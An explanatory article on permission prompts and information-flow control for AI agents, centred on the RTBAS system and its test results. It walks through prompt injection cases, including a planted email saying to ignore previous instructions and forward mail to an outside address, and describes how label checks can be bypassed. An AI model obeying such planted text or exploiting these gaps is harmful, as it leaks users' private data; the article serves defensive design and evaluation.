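# Missed data leaks and unnecessary prompts in AI agent permission design

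## What does a permission prompt decide, and how can it go wrong?

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model carries out tasks for a user by operating other software, for example to read email, search for flights or make a payment. The model only produces text, and some of that text is a tool call, a request to run an outside function such as sending a message or charging a card. Any tool call can carry private data to someone who should not have it, so the agent's makers need a way to decide which calls go ahead. One common way is the permission prompt, a question that pauses a tool call until the user allows or refuses it.

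Permission designs can fail in opposite ways. A missed leak occurs when private data goes to an inappropriate recipient because no human or automatic safeguard stopped the call. An unnecessary prompt interrupts the user over a call that exposed nothing they needed to decide about. A designer can give the user a chance to stop every leak by asking before every call, or eliminate unnecessary prompts by never asking, but reducing both errors at once is much harder.

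### The agent loop

Most agents run on the same cycle, which *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes step by step. The application sends the model the conversation so far and descriptions of the available tools. The model replies with either an answer for the user or a tool call, which names a tool and supplies its arguments (the values the tool needs, such as a date or an email address). The application runs any tool call, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. The cycle ends when the model produces a final answer.

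Suppose a user asks an agent to book a flight to Lisbon on Friday. The model first calls a flight-search tool with the city and date, and the resulting list of flights is added to the conversation. The model then makes a second call to fetch the user's saved card and passport numbers, and a third to send those numbers to the airline's booking tool. After the airline's confirmation is added to the conversation, the model tells the user that the flight is booked.

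The model requests each tool call, and the application executes it. Before executing a call, the application can inspect it with ordinary program code, and a permission prompt belongs at this point. The conversation, which engineers call the context, keeps growing, so the card number that the agent fetched for the airline is still there when the user moves on to something unrelated. In *RTBAS*, which describes a system for controlling what agents disclose, Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out that any data in this history could in theory influence the next tool call.

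### Two routes to a leak

An agent can leak private data by accident, without any attacker. *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send a colleague the list of office supplies. The shopping list open on the user's screen, which is in the agent's context, also contains personal items, and the agent includes them in the call that sends the message.

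The other route is prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in content that the agent will read. Costa and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to summarize recent emails about a project and send the summary to the user's manager. One of the emails contains an instruction to ignore previous instructions and send the top email in the mailbox to an outside address. Language models cannot reliably tell a user's instructions from instructions that appear in a document, so the model may generate the call that sends the email to that address.

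Some attacks leave the user's task unchanged but get the agent to share too much. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies planted text that claims a form requires extra personal details. The agent then makes the call the user asked for, but includes details the user didn't want to give.

A safeguard that only searches for planted instructions will therefore find nothing wrong with the shopping list. Checking the call itself can catch both kinds of leak, because both require a call. The specification of the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to tools, recommends that applications show users a call's inputs before it runs, to avoid "malicious or accidental data exfiltration". It also recommends that a human always be able to deny a call.

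### Run, block or ask

A safeguard can run a proposed call, block it or ask the user. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its programming agent, describes corresponding allow, deny and ask rules. The program around the model enforces these rules, so text that misleads the model can change what it requests but not the rules themselves.

A Claude Code prompt for running a project's tests shows a short description of the action, the exact command, and a question about whether to proceed. The user can say yes, say no, or say yes and turn off future prompts for commands of that type. A plain yes allows only this call, with these arguments.

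A user who approves an action has also made a decision about the data only if the prompt shows that data. Dong and colleagues note that many interfaces show only the agent's final response or a high-level summary of its action, so the user may never see the values that the call transmitted. Someone who approves "send message to colleague" without seeing the message has agreed to send it without knowing what personal information it contains.

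The table sets out what can happen to different calls.

| The proposed call | Safeguard runs it | Safeguard blocks it | Safeguard asks the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends private data to an inappropriate recipient | Missed leak | Leak prevented | Leak prevented if the user refuses; missed leak if the user allows it |
| Sends private data that the task needs to an appropriate recipient | Task proceeds, though the user had no say at that moment | Needed data withheld; task fails | Task proceeds if the user allows it; task fails if the user refuses |
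| Exposes no private data and does what the user wanted | Task proceeds | Task fails for no benefit | Unnecessary prompt |

The table contains a third error besides the missed leak and the unnecessary prompt, in which a safeguard withholds data that the task needs and the task fails. If a safeguard blocks the call that sends a card number to the airline, or hides the number from the model so that the model cannot enter it, the user gets no flight. Nothing leaks and no prompt interrupts the user, so a study that counts only leaks and prompts will score the failed booking as a success.

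Some studies count this error as one of the others. Zhong and colleagues test a policy that hides all private data from the agent and never asks the user anything. When that policy withholds a card number from a flight booking, they count the case as a false negative because the user should have had the chance to decide whether to release the number. Most readers will take "false negative" to mean a leak that got through. The complaint about the policy is fair, but leaving the user without a flight booking calls for a different remedy than exposing their card number.

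For each test scenario, Goel and Gurevych separately record whether the agent's message includes the items it must share, whether it includes any item it must not share, and whether the agent declined to act. They then divide the leakage rate by the share of scenarios in which the agent did not refuse. Without this adjustment, an agent could look discreet just because it refused often. For example, an agent that refuses half of all scenarios and leaks in a quarter of all scenarios has leaked in half of those it attempted.

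### The same card number, two recipients

A program can't prevent leaks just by blocking a list of secret items, because whether sharing an item is a leak can depend on who receives it. A user who books a flight wants the airline to have their card number, but sending the same number to a stranger would be a serious leak.

The usual explanation of the difference comes from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who argued in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) that protecting privacy means respecting the norms of the context in which people gather and pass on information. Later work breaks a flow of information into five parts: the sender, the recipient, the person the data is about, the type of information, and the conditions under which the sender may share it. In the card example, only the recipient and the conditions change. The conditions change because the airline receives the number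 to take a payment that the user requested.

Whether an agent should share information can depend on the purpose, even when the recipient is the same. Dong and colleagues observe that a postal address is appropriate for a delivery but may not be for a product support request, though the same shop could receive both. Similarly, Zhou and Zhang (2026) argue in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that an agent's right to open a document need not include the right to transmit it. Ordinary tool permissions miss this distinction because they determine only whether the agent may use the email tool, not what it may put in the email.

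People also disagree about particular cases, including whether a prompt is unnecessary. *Say Something Else* (2026), a study of how agents can limit what they disclose, notes that a detail may be fine to share with a close friend but risky to share with a manager, and that people's views of what violates privacy vary with their experience and preferences. When a user asks for a flight, for example, Zhong and colleagues treat handing over the card number as a separate decision, so in their tests they count a prompt at that point as correct. A researcher who took the original request as consent would count the same prompt as unnecessary and report a worse figure for the same system.

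### Error rates, for the detector and for the whole system

Researchers usually report two error rates for a safeguard. The false negative rate is normally the share of harmful calls it lets through, and the false positive rate is normally the share of harmless calls it flags. Zhong and colleagues instead divide by test cases, each of which may involve several calls. Their paper also swaps the two definitions relative to how its results use them, so readers have to go by the results.

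Both rates describe a detector, the part of the system that picks out suspicious calls. When the detector's only response is to ask the user, the number of leaks also depends on the answers. Let *m* be the detector's false negative rate and *a* the share of flagged harmful calls that the user allows anyway. The share of harmful calls that end in a leak is then

*m* + (1 − *m*) × *a*.

A system's false negative rate can be much higher than its detector's. Suppose ten of an agent's calls would leak data, and the detector has a false negative rate of 10%. It misses one of these calls and prompts the user about the other nine. If the user allows three of the nine, four of the ten leaks happen, so the system's false negative rate is 40%.

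If the false positive rate is 5%, the detector also flags about 50 of the 990 harmless calls. The user sees about 59 prompts, of which only nine concern a real leak. Approval fatigue, the decline in attention as a person answers many permission prompts, may then raise *a*. So making the detector more sensitive lowers *m* but may increase total leaks if the user gets used to clicking yes because of the extra prompts. If the user instead refuses a harmless call, the task fails, and neither of the detector's rates measures that failure.

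*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) argues that the system cannot stop asking people altogether, because some decisions depend on facts that appear nowhere in the user's request. An action may look relevant to the task and still cross a boundary the user never stated. A better detector does not help with that, since only the user knows the missing fact.

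### Labels and information-flow control

A system can track where its data came from instead of guessing whether a call looks suspicious. It gives each piece of data a label that records how secret the data is and how far the system trusts its source. Information-flow control means tracking these labels through a computation and checking them before data leaves or an action takes place. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) cites work from 1976 for the underlying idea. According to *SPA* (2026), a design for agents, the secrecy part of the label is meant to keep sensitive data from unauthorised destinations, and the trust part is meant to keep unreliable data from influencing actions that need reliable inputs. Costa and colleagues show how labels combine. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and David may read another, then only Ben and Carla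 may read a text that draws on both. Before sending a message, the system checks that every recipient is a permitted reader. Before taking any action with real consequences, it checks that no untrusted data shaped the request. The reader check would catch the personal items on the shopping list, provided that their label named only the user as a permitted reader. The trust check would catch the planted email because it came from an untrusted source.

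These checks are only as reliable as their labels, and Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that each agent's developers will probably have to supply the labels and rules. Some tasks also require exceptions. Zhou and Zhang distinguish endorsement, which lets less trusted data influence a protected decision, from declassification, which permits the release of restricted data. A more basic difficulty is that engineers can trace which values went into an ordinary program's result, but they can't directly see which parts of its context a language model used. The cautious approach is to assume that everything in the context influenced the output, so every output takes on the most restrictive labels present. This causes label creep, in which restrictive labels spread to outputs that did not depend on the restricted data. Once the agent has fetched a card number to book the flight, even a search for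 the weather in Lisbon carries the card number's label, so the system halts the search to ask for permission.

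## How do always-confirm, redaction and selective propagation treat the same tool call?

Suppose an agent's conversation already contains the user's passport and card numbers, because the agent fetched them earlier to book a hotel. The user now asks for flights to Lisbon on Friday, then asks the agent to book one of them. The search needs only a city and a date, while the booking needs both numbers.

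### One conversation, three policies

Always-confirm asks the user before every tool call, so this user answers two prompts. Zhong and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPTs, customised versions of ChatGPT, work this way. The prompt for the search is unnecessary if the call contains only the city and the date. But the model can draw on the whole conversation and could mistakenly put the passport number in a notes field of the search form. Under always-confirm, only the user can catch that mistake, by spotting the number in a prompt for what looks like a routine search.

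Redact-all replaces every private item with a placeholder before the model generates anything, and it never prompts the user. The model never receives the passport number, so the search runs and can't contain it, but the booking, which needs it, fails.

Selective propagation gives the model only the data that the next step needs and asks the user only if that data is too sensitive for the tool. It hides both numbers during the search, which runs without a prompt. For the booking, it gives the model both numbers and asks the user before the call runs.

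| Policy | Flight search | Booking | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-confirm | Model receives both numbers; user must approve | Model receives both numbers; user must approve | 2 |
| Redact-all | Numbers hidden; search runs | Numbers hidden; booking fails | 0 |
| Selective propagation | Numbers hidden; search runs | Model receives both numbers; user must approve | 1 |

The last row assumes that the system correctly works out which data each step needs. This is the hard part, and most of the mechanisms described below address it.

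### Label creep, and earlier ways around it

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that the only safe assumption at present is the one that causes label creep, that everything in the conversation influences the next call. Zhong and colleagues call this approach naive tainting. In the flight example, it produces the same two prompts as always-confirm.

The problem also grows as the conversation goes on. The call that returns the list of flights has a private label, so the list becomes private too, although anyone can look it up on the airline's website. If the user then asks the agent to send the list to a friend, the system halts again. In *APPA*, a design for agents that need to recover from blocked calls, Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026) prove that a conversation's label can only become more restrictive as more data enters the conversation, so reading more data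 will never fix a call that failed because the label was too restrictive. They argue that ordinary label tracking therefore either blocks harmless actions or leaves the agent permanently stuck.

Researchers had already looked for ways to keep labels from spreading so far. In 2024 Siddiqui and colleagues proposed searching for a smaller part of the conversation that leads the model to a similar response, and regenerating the response from that part alone. Costa and colleagues explain that the new response can be about as useful as the original while carrying a less restrictive label. But Zhong and colleagues estimate that even an optimised version of the search needs 16 to 64 extra model calls when there are four to six levels of label. They also point out that the method labels only the response, and doesn't check tool calls or provide a way to ask the user. *System-Level Defense against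 Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2024) instead kept untrusted content out of the step in which the model plans what to do.

Work on data minimisation starts from the data instead of the labels. AirGapAgent, a 2024 design, gives an agent only the personal data its task requires. *AgentPrivArena* (2026) adds the option of replacing details with something more general, as a middle ground between passing an item on and blocking it. An agent could then give a hotel the user's home city instead of the full address.

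RTBAS, which Zhong and colleagues published in February 2025, withholds data that the next step doesn't need and uses labels to decide when to ask the user.

### Four labels and one check

RTBAS needs a set of labels and a rule for comparing them. The simplest version has two levels of trust and two levels of secrecy, which gives four labels:

*L* = {(Trusted, Public), (Untrusted, Public), (Trusted, Private), (Untrusted, Private)}.

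The symbol ⊑, read as "may flow to", orders these labels. Information may flow from one label to another if the second is at least as restrictive in both parts. So (Trusted, Public) may flow to any of the four labels, and any of them may flow to (Untrusted, Private). Neither (Untrusted, Public) nor (Trusted, Private) may flow to the other, since each is more restrictive in one part. This ordering is a lattice, so any two labels have a least restrictive label that both may flow to.

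That covering label is the join of the two, written ⊔. It takes the less trusted and the more secret of the two values:

(Untrusted, Public) ⊔ (Trusted, Private) = (Untrusted, Private).

With four labels, a conversation that starts as trusted and public can tighten at most twice before it reaches (Untrusted, Private), where it stays.

The developer and the user also agree on a policy *P*, which assigns a label to each proposed call. *P*(*t*) is the most restrictive label under which the call *t* may run without a prompt. Let *ℓ* be the join of the labels on all the data relevant to the call. The call runs without a prompt if and only if

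*ℓ* ⊑ *P*(*t*).

A flight search with the policy (Untrusted, Public) may draw on text from strangers but not on private data. A booking with the policy (Trusted, Public) may draw on neither unless the user agrees.

### How RTBAS handles a call

For the flight search, RTBAS works through these steps:

1. **It divides the conversation into labelled regions.** A region can be a whole message or part of one. In an email, for example, a developer might label the subject and body untrusted, because anyone can write instructions there, but label the sender's address trusted because it has to follow a strict format. Here the user's request is (Trusted, Public), and the passport and card numbers are both (Trusted, Private).
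2. **A dependency screener selects the relevant regions.** The screener is a separate component that runs before the model generates its next message. For the search it should select only the user's request.
3. **The system joins the labels of the selected regions.** With only the request selected, *ℓ* = (Trusted, Public).
4. **It hides every region whose label may not flow to *ℓ*.** A private label may not flow to a public one, so placeholders replace both numbers.
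5. **The model generates a tool call from what remains.** It requests flights to Lisbon on Friday.
6. **The system checks the call against the policy.** Since (Trusted, Public) ⊑ (Untrusted, Public), the search passes.
7. **It runs the call, or asks the user if the check failed.** The search runs without a prompt.
8. **It labels the result.** The list of flights takes the join of *ℓ* and the label that the search tool puts on its own output. If the tool returns trusted, public data, the list is (Trusted, Public).

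For the booking, the screener should select the new request, the chosen flight and both numbers. The joined label is now (Trusted, Private), so the model receives everything. Private data may not flow to a tool whose policy is (Trusted, Public), so the check fails and the system asks the user. If the user refuses, the system skips the call. If the user agrees, the booking runs. The approval covers only that call and doesn't loosen any labels, so the booking's confirmation carries the label (Trusted, Private) from then on.

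If the list of flights included travellers' reviews that the developer had labelled untrusted, a booking that drew on those reviews would have the label (Untrusted, Private). The private numbers and the possibility that a stranger's text had steered the booking would then give the system two reasons to ask.

Step 4 separates RTBAS from a system that only estimates which data affected a call. In such a system, the model still receives the passport number, so an estimate that the number had no effect on a search could be wrong. RTBAS makes its estimate before the model generates the call, then removes the more restricted data so that it can't affect the call.

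### Two kinds of screener

Zhong and colleagues built two screeners. One is a second language model acting as a judge. The system puts numbered markers around every region, and the judge lists the regions that matter for the next step. The instructions appear both before and after the conversation, so that the judge is less likely to miss them in a long text. The system forces the judge to answer with a tool call, so that a program can read the list. One call covers all the regions, which avoids the compute-heavy search in Siddiqui and colleagues' method.

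The other screener uses attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs earlier pieces of text as it produces the next one. It scores each token (a word or part of a word) in the conversation by estimating how much harder the output would be to predict without it. Deleting tokens one at a time and rerunning the model would take too long, so the screener approximates the effect. It multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the prediction error with respect to that weight, then adds up the absolute values of the products across the model. A small neural network then classifies each region as relevant or not using summary statistics of its scores, such as their average and 99th percentile.

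This method needs access to a model's internal workings, which companies don't give for models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o. The screener therefore uses attention from a small open model, on the assumption that text which matters to one model matters to the other. Zhong and colleagues tested this assumption on 3,424 pairs of tool calls and pieces of text, scoring each piece relative to the highest-scoring token in the conversation. When the call didn't depend on the text, 74% to 86% of scores were below 0.2. When it did, 14% were below 0.2 for calls made by GPT-4o and 44% for calls made by Anthropic's Claude. The scores help identify dependencies, but a cut-off at 0.2 would have missed almost half of Claude's. The trained classifier, which uses more than a single score, was right 81% of the time on test data.

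Later evidence is less favourable to the attention method. *GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a rival way to measure influence inside a model, reimplemented the method and ran it on records of agents doing web tasks. It measured what share of the highest-scoring tokens before each action were private. If the method works, that share should be higher in runs where the agent leaked something. The paper reports the probability that a leaking run scores above a harmless one, where 0.5 is chance. Averaged over six models, the attention method scored between 0.54 and 0.57, depending on how many top tokens were counted, while the rival method scored between 0.64 and 0.75. The attention method reached as high as 0.84 on one set of prompt injection tests, so its weakness may be specific to private data.

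Štorek and colleagues had a stake in the result, and they tested only how well the method ranks tokens, not RTBAS as a whole. Still, a ranking this close to chance suggests that an attention screener would often select the wrong private regions.

Each screener also roughly doubled the agent's cost and running time on a set of banking tasks. The judge runs before every new message. The attention screener needs an output to analyse, so the agent's model first generates a draft from the full conversation, then generates the real message after the redaction.

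### When the screener gets it wrong

A screener can select too many regions. Suppose it selects the passport number during the flight search, perhaps because international travel requires a passport. The joined label becomes (Trusted, Private), both numbers stay visible to the model, and the check fails. As with always-confirm, the user then gets an unnecessary prompt about a search that may contain only a city and a date.

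The mistake can also affect later steps. If the user approves the search, the list of flights inherits the private label. When the user later asks the agent to send the list to a friend, the system will still ask for approval, even if the screener correctly selects only the list. Zhong and colleagues found a similar mistake in their tests, where the screener treated the user's booking history as relevant to a new flight lookup.

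RTBAS can cause an unnecessary prompt even when the screener makes no mistake. The model may propose several calls in one message, and RTBAS checks all of them against the same joined label. If the model proposes the booking together with a weather lookup for Lisbon, the lookup gets the booking's private label and needs approval too.

A screener can also select too few regions. Suppose that for the booking it selects the request and the chosen flight but neither number. The joined label is (Trusted, Public), so placeholders replace both numbers. The model may still propose a booking, and the call passes the check because it uses no private data. The airline then rejects the booking because it lacks a valid card. As under redact-all, the user doesn't get a flight and never sees a prompt.

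With only four labels, the booking still succeeds if the screener selects the card number but misses the passport number, because the two happen to share a label. The card number raises the joined label to (Trusted, Private), and step 4 then leaves every region with that label visible, including the passport number.

The same coarseness is a weakness in other tasks. Paying for a seat upgrade requires only the card number, but the model also receives the passport number and could include it in the call. The user will expect a prompt, since the payment does involve private data, and could approve the release of both numbers without reading the details.

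Finer labels solve this problem. Zhong and colleagues note that their method works with any lattice, and some of their tests label data by category. The secrecy part of a label can then be a set, such as {card} or {passport}, and a join combines the sets. When only the card is relevant, the joined set is {card}, so the system hides the passport number during the seat upgrade. The prompt can also name the categories involved. Zhong and colleagues point out that a user may be willing to release a card number to book a flight but hesitate to release a social security number.

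Finer labels leave the screener less room for error. If it selects the card but misses the passport number, the system hides the passport number and the booking fails. With coarse labels, an agent can complete the task despite an incomplete selection, but only because the model receives more private data than it needs.

### Can a screener mistake cause a leak?

Zhong and colleagues claim that "incorrect decisions by our dependency screener approaches cannot compromise security". This sounds too strong for a system that relies on a fallible model, but there is a short argument for it. Step 4 leaves a region *r* visible only if its label *ℓᵣ* may flow to the joined label *ℓ*. Step 6 lets a call run without a prompt only if *ℓ* may flow to the call's policy. So for every region that the model received before a call that ran without a prompt,

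*ℓᵣ* ⊑ *ℓ* ⊑ *P*(*t*).

The model never received anything more restricted than the policy allows, regardless of how the screener made its selection. A screener that chose regions at random would prompt the user too often and break many tasks, but it could not get a passport number past the check.

The argument also covers a screener under attack. The screener can choose which labels to join but can't change any of them. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) cites evidence that adversarial text can manipulate language models that act as judges, as the screener does. A planted review could contain an instruction to select the passport number. If the screener followed it, the joined label would rise and trigger a prompt. If the review instead caused the screener to leave it out, the system would either hide the review or, if other untrusted text was relevant, keep the untrusted label on the call.

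The argument rules out a call that carries forbidden data without a prompt, but not a leak that the user approves, so the claim is best read as being about unapproved leaks. A screener mistake can't bypass the prompt, but it can weaken the user's protection. If the screener wrongly selects the passport number during the search, the model receives a number that it should never have had, and only the user's answer to the prompt can keep that number from the search site. With a correct selection, the number could not have been in the call.

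Even in this narrower sense, the claim depends on conditions that no screener can enforce.

RTBAS depends on correct labels because it treats any unlabelled region as trusted and public. If the user types a passport number into the chat and the developer has labelled only tool outputs, the system will let the agent send that number anywhere. Zhong and colleagues found the equivalent problem with trust. In one of their prompt injection tests, a possible injection appeared in text that was labelled trusted because the user had written it, and the system did not track it. They call this a major limitation of their mechanism and of information-flow control in general.

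Kravchenko and colleagues choose a safer default, treating data from an unlabelled tool as unknown. The data can move through intermediate steps, but when a check depends on it, the system must either work out a proper label by an approved method or refuse the call. This prevents the leak but blocks more harmless calls when developers haven't finished their labelling.

**The policy must be right.** If a developer gives the booking tool the policy (Trusted, Private), the agent can send the card number to any site the tool reaches without ever prompting the user. *P* can assign the same tool different policies depending on the values in the call, so a developer could allow one airline and require a prompt for every other recipient. But someone has to write those distinctions down, and the formula applies whatever policy it is given, even a careless one.

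**Tools must not turn private data into public data.** Zhong and colleagues give the example of an agent with a tool that sends messages and may handle private data, and another that reads sent messages and labels everything it returns as public. Suppose the agent messages the passport number to the user as a reminder. When the agent later reads the sent messages, the tool returns the number with a public label. The agent can then put the number in a flight search and the check will pass, although every component of RTBAS has worked as designed.

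Zhong and colleagues deal with this by assuming that tools comply with the policy internally. Costa and colleagues include the storage behind the tools in their formal model. When a tool writes data, the stored copy gets the call's label, and any tool that reads the copy passes the label on. The reminder would then come back labeled private. In practice, this requires knowing which stored data each tool reads and writes, which may be difficult when another company runs the tool.

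A tool can also bypass the check by reading and sending private data in a single call. Kravchenko and colleagues describe one that reads a confidential ledger and emails it to an outside address. A travel tool that took the passport number from a saved profile and sent it to an airline would work the same way. RTBAS compares the policy with the label of the data that the model received before the call, and adds the tool's own label only when the result comes back. If the model never received the passport number, the label before the call is public, so the booking runs without a prompt and the number is sent before the private label is added.

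Kravchenko and colleagues prove that a check of the earlier label alone can't prevent this. Their remedy is to include the data that the tool will read. If *d*(*t*) is the label of that data, then in the notation used here the check becomes

*ℓ* ⊔ *d*(*t*) ⊑ *P*(*t*).

The travel tool now fails the check before it reads anything. The check relies on the developer declaring *d*(*t*) correctly in advance, so Kravchenko and colleagues check the result again when it comes back, but the second check can't take back a number the tool has already sent.

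**Choices can reveal private data too.** Suppose the user tells the agent to search for business-class seats if their account holds more than €1,000, and for economy seats otherwise. A business-class search contains no private number, but anyone who sees it and knows the instruction can infer that the account holds more than €1,000. RTBAS handles the search itself well. The model must see the balance to follow the instruction, so the search takes on the balance's private label and needs approval. *SPA* gets the same result for plans written in advance as programs, by giving every step inside an "if" the label of the condition.

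Other inferences are harder to prevent. The RTBAS screener reads the whole conversation, including the private parts, and its selection is not itself labeled. With four labels, the selection affects what the model receives only by determining which label results, so it can reveal very little at each step. But an observer can also learn from the order of an agent's calls, or from a call it doesn't make. Costa and colleagues show that their label tracking stops private data from flowing directly into a call, but acknowledge that it doesn't stop inferences of this kind. Preventing those too would essentially bar an agent from calling any tool that might write public data once it had read anything private. They consider that too restrictive and accept the weaker guarantee.

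## How many leaks and unnecessary prompts did each policy produce in a direct test?

Zhong and colleagues tested always-confirm, redact-all and both versions of RTBAS on the same 37 tasks. RTBAS caused fewer unnecessary prompts than always-confirm, and it left the user out of fewer decisions than redact-all did. A "miss" in this test usually means that a task failed for lack of data, not that private data reached the wrong person.

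### How the test worked

Zhong and colleagues knew of no comprehensive benchmark for privacy leaks by agents that use tools, so they wrote their own test cases. Twelve involve payments on Venmo, where the private data includes account balances and lists of friends. Twelve involve booking flights, where it includes card and passport numbers. Thirteen involve shopping on Amazon, where it includes past orders.

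Each case starts with an earlier exchange between the user and the agent, which may already contain private data. The user then gives the agent a task that takes one or more tool calls. Some tasks require private data. In the others, the agent encounters private data it doesn't need, so a policy that prompts the user whenever private data is present will produce unnecessary prompts.

The researchers marked by hand whether each of the agents' calls needed the user's confirmation. They also compared the policies with a human expert, who chose the tool calls in place of the model and decided when to ask. No real users took part.

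The paper reports the results as rates. Multiplying them by 37 gives whole numbers of cases:

| Policy | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Redact-all | 0 of 37 (0%) | 19 of 37 (51.4%) |
| Always-confirm | 11 of 37 (29.7%) | 0 of 37 (0%) |
| RTBAS with the judge screener | 3 of 37 (8.1%) | 4 of 37 (10.8%) |
| RTBAS with the attention screener | 6 of 37 (16.2%) | 4 of 37 (10.8%) |

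A false positive here is a case with an unnecessary prompt, and a false negative is a case in which the policy should have asked the user but didn't. The paper swaps these definitions, which must be a slip. Under its wording, always-confirm would have failed to flag a leak in 30% of cases, which is impossible for a policy that flags every call.

The false negatives break down by domain as follows:

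| Domain | Cases | Redact-all | RTBAS with the judge screener |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | 12 | 8 | 2 |
| Flight booking | 12 | 7 | 1 |
| Shopping | 13 | 4 | 1 |

Redact-all did best in shopping because many shopping tasks, such as searching for a product, require no private data, while payments nearly always involve some.

### The missing denominators

These rates are shares of all 37 cases. Redact-all never asks, so its misses are all the cases that needed a prompt. If the researchers' labels were the same for each policy, there were 19 such cases, and RTBAS missed 4 of them, or 21%, about twice the published figure.

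The remaining 18 cases apparently needed no prompt. If so, the false positive rate would be 17% for the judge screener, 33% for the attention screener and 61% for always-confirm. These estimates are rougher because one case can include both calls that need a prompt and calls that don't. For example, a flight task might include an unnecessary prompt for the search and a necessary one for the booking.

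Always-confirm's count of 11 false positives also seems too low. Every case involves at least one tool call, so a policy that asked before every call should have caused an unnecessary prompt in all 18 of those cases. Zhong and colleagues describe the policy as flagging a call whenever the conversation contains any private data, which is narrower than asking every time and may explain the gap.

Counting by case also hides how often the user is interrupted, because a task with four unnecessary prompts counts the same as a task with one. The drop from 11 cases to 3 shows that RTBAS avoided unnecessary prompts in more tasks, but not how many prompts it avoided.

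### What a false negative meant

None of redact-all's 19 false negatives exposed private data, because the model never had any. RTBAS's four probably didn't either, because the researchers supplied the labels and, with correct labels, RTBAS can't release restricted data without a prompt. The false negative column counts how often each policy failed to offer the user a choice, and it may not include any actual leaks of private data.

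Always-confirm scores zero misses because it always asks the user, and Zhong and colleagues count asking as a success whatever the user would have answered. Its real miss rate is the share of harmful calls that users allow, which is unlikely to be zero. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025), a study of permission decisions, found that only 3% of participants never shared more than they needed to.

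### Task success when users refuse or allow everything

Zhong and colleagues worked out how many tasks would succeed if the user refused every prompt, and how many would succeed if the user allowed every prompt. They didn't simulate a typical user.

If the user refuses every prompt, always-confirm completes no tasks, because every task needs at least one call. Redact-all never prompts the user, so it completes 35% of tasks however the user behaves. RTBAS completes 40% with the judge screener and 43% with the attention screener. This is only two or three more tasks than redact-all, so a user who always refuses gains little from selective propagation.

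The benefit comes when the user sometimes approves a request. If the user allows everything, always-confirm completes 91% of tasks overall and 83% of payment tasks. The two versions of RTBAS complete 83% and 75% of payment tasks, so a user who allows everything would complete about as many payments under RTBAS as under always-confirm. In shopping, RTBAS completed 53% of tasks without the user approving anything.

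Redact-all's 35% completion rate is also too low to be explained only by tasks that required the agent to send private data. It completed 13 tasks, so at least five of the 18 cases that seem to have needed no prompt also failed. Some of these failures may be ordinary mistakes by the model, but an agent can also need private data that it never sends, such as someone's preferences when choosing which products to recommend.

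Zhong and colleagues write that in all but one task, RTBAS ran the same calls without confirmation as the human expert. This is hard to reconcile with the judge screener's three unnecessary prompts and four misses. The claim seems to rest on the comparison in which the user refuses every prompt. There, they report that RTBAS lost one task out of 15 relative to the expert. Their conclusion's phrase "near-oracle performance" fits that comparison better than it fits the error rates.

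### Did the prompts name the right data?

Zhong and colleagues used labels that name categories of data, such as card numbers. They measured the share of tool calls, rather than cases, for which each policy's label exactly matched their own.

The judge screener got the label exactly right 70% of the time, and the attention screener 57.3%. Always-confirm was right 56.7% of the time by assuming that each call releases every available secret. Redact-all, which assumes that no private data is involved, was right 22.3% of the time.

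The attention screener therefore barely improved on assuming the worst. Always-confirm's score also suggests that in more than half of the calls, the conversation held no private data beyond what the call used. Assuming the worst would work much less well for a real assistant that has read months of email, because the assistant would have far more irrelevant data to sort through.

A wrong label can also mislead the user. If a prompt lists a passport number that the call doesn't use, the user may refuse a harmless booking.

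The attention screener may produce extra false positives partly because attention doesn't reliably show which text a model uses. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which presents a later method for tracking which inputs a model's output depends on, proves that part of a model can attend heavily to text without using it. An attention screener can therefore mark a passport number as relevant to a flight search just because the model attended to it.

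### Time and cost

Zhong and colleagues measured running costs on a set of banking tasks:

| System | Cost per task | Time | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with no defence | $0.015 | 4.4 seconds | 2,710 |
| RTBAS with the attention screener | $0.028 | 8.7 seconds | 5,049 |
| RTBAS with the judge screener | $0.032 | 9.7 seconds | 5,852 |

An extra five seconds may be less annoying than an extra prompt, but the delay occurs on every task, including those that would never have caused a prompt. Zhong and colleagues suggest using smaller models as screeners. Small models that ran locally performed poorly in their early experiments, but the researchers think further training could help.

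### The prompt injection test

The 37 cases contain no attackers. To test RTBAS against prompt injection, Zhong and colleagues used AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024. It gives an agent realistic tasks in four settings, together with the tools each setting needs: 16 tasks in banking, 20 in travel, 21 in the workplace chat program Slack and 40 in an office workspace with email, calendars and files. (The RTBAS paper's text gives the total as 79, but its own breakdown adds up to 97.)

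Each setting also has a list of attacks. For example, an attacker might plant text in a hotel review that tells the agent to make a booking or email out private data. AgentDojo pairs every task with every attack in the same setting, which makes 629 combinations. It then checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether the attack succeeded.

Zhong and colleagues labelled text from outside sources as untrusted and required trusted inputs for tools with serious side effects, such as sending money. The test had no users. The system skipped any call that broke the policy, as if a user had refused every prompt.

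RTBAS stopped every attack that broke the policy. With attacks present, its task completion was less than 1% below that of an agent with no defence when it used the judge screener, and 3% below with the attention screener. Without attacks, the losses were 10% with the judge screener and 7.4% with the attention screener. Stopping every attack depended on the system refusing every suspicious call. If it had asked users instead, some might have approved the attacker's request.

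The loss varied widely between settings. In travel and the workspace, the agent with RTBAS completed about 5% more tasks than the undefended agent when there were no attacks. Zhong and colleagues think the policy suited these settings because it could separate trusted from untrusted data precisely. In Slack, the agent completed only 33% of tasks with the attention screener and 22% with the judge screener.

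Many of the Slack tasks ask the agent to read a web page and act on it. A user might ask the agent to summarize a page and post the summary to a channel. Even a perfect screener would select untrusted text for this task, because the summary has to draw on the page and anyone could have written it. If the page contains planted instructions, posting them could pass the attack on to other agents that read the channel.

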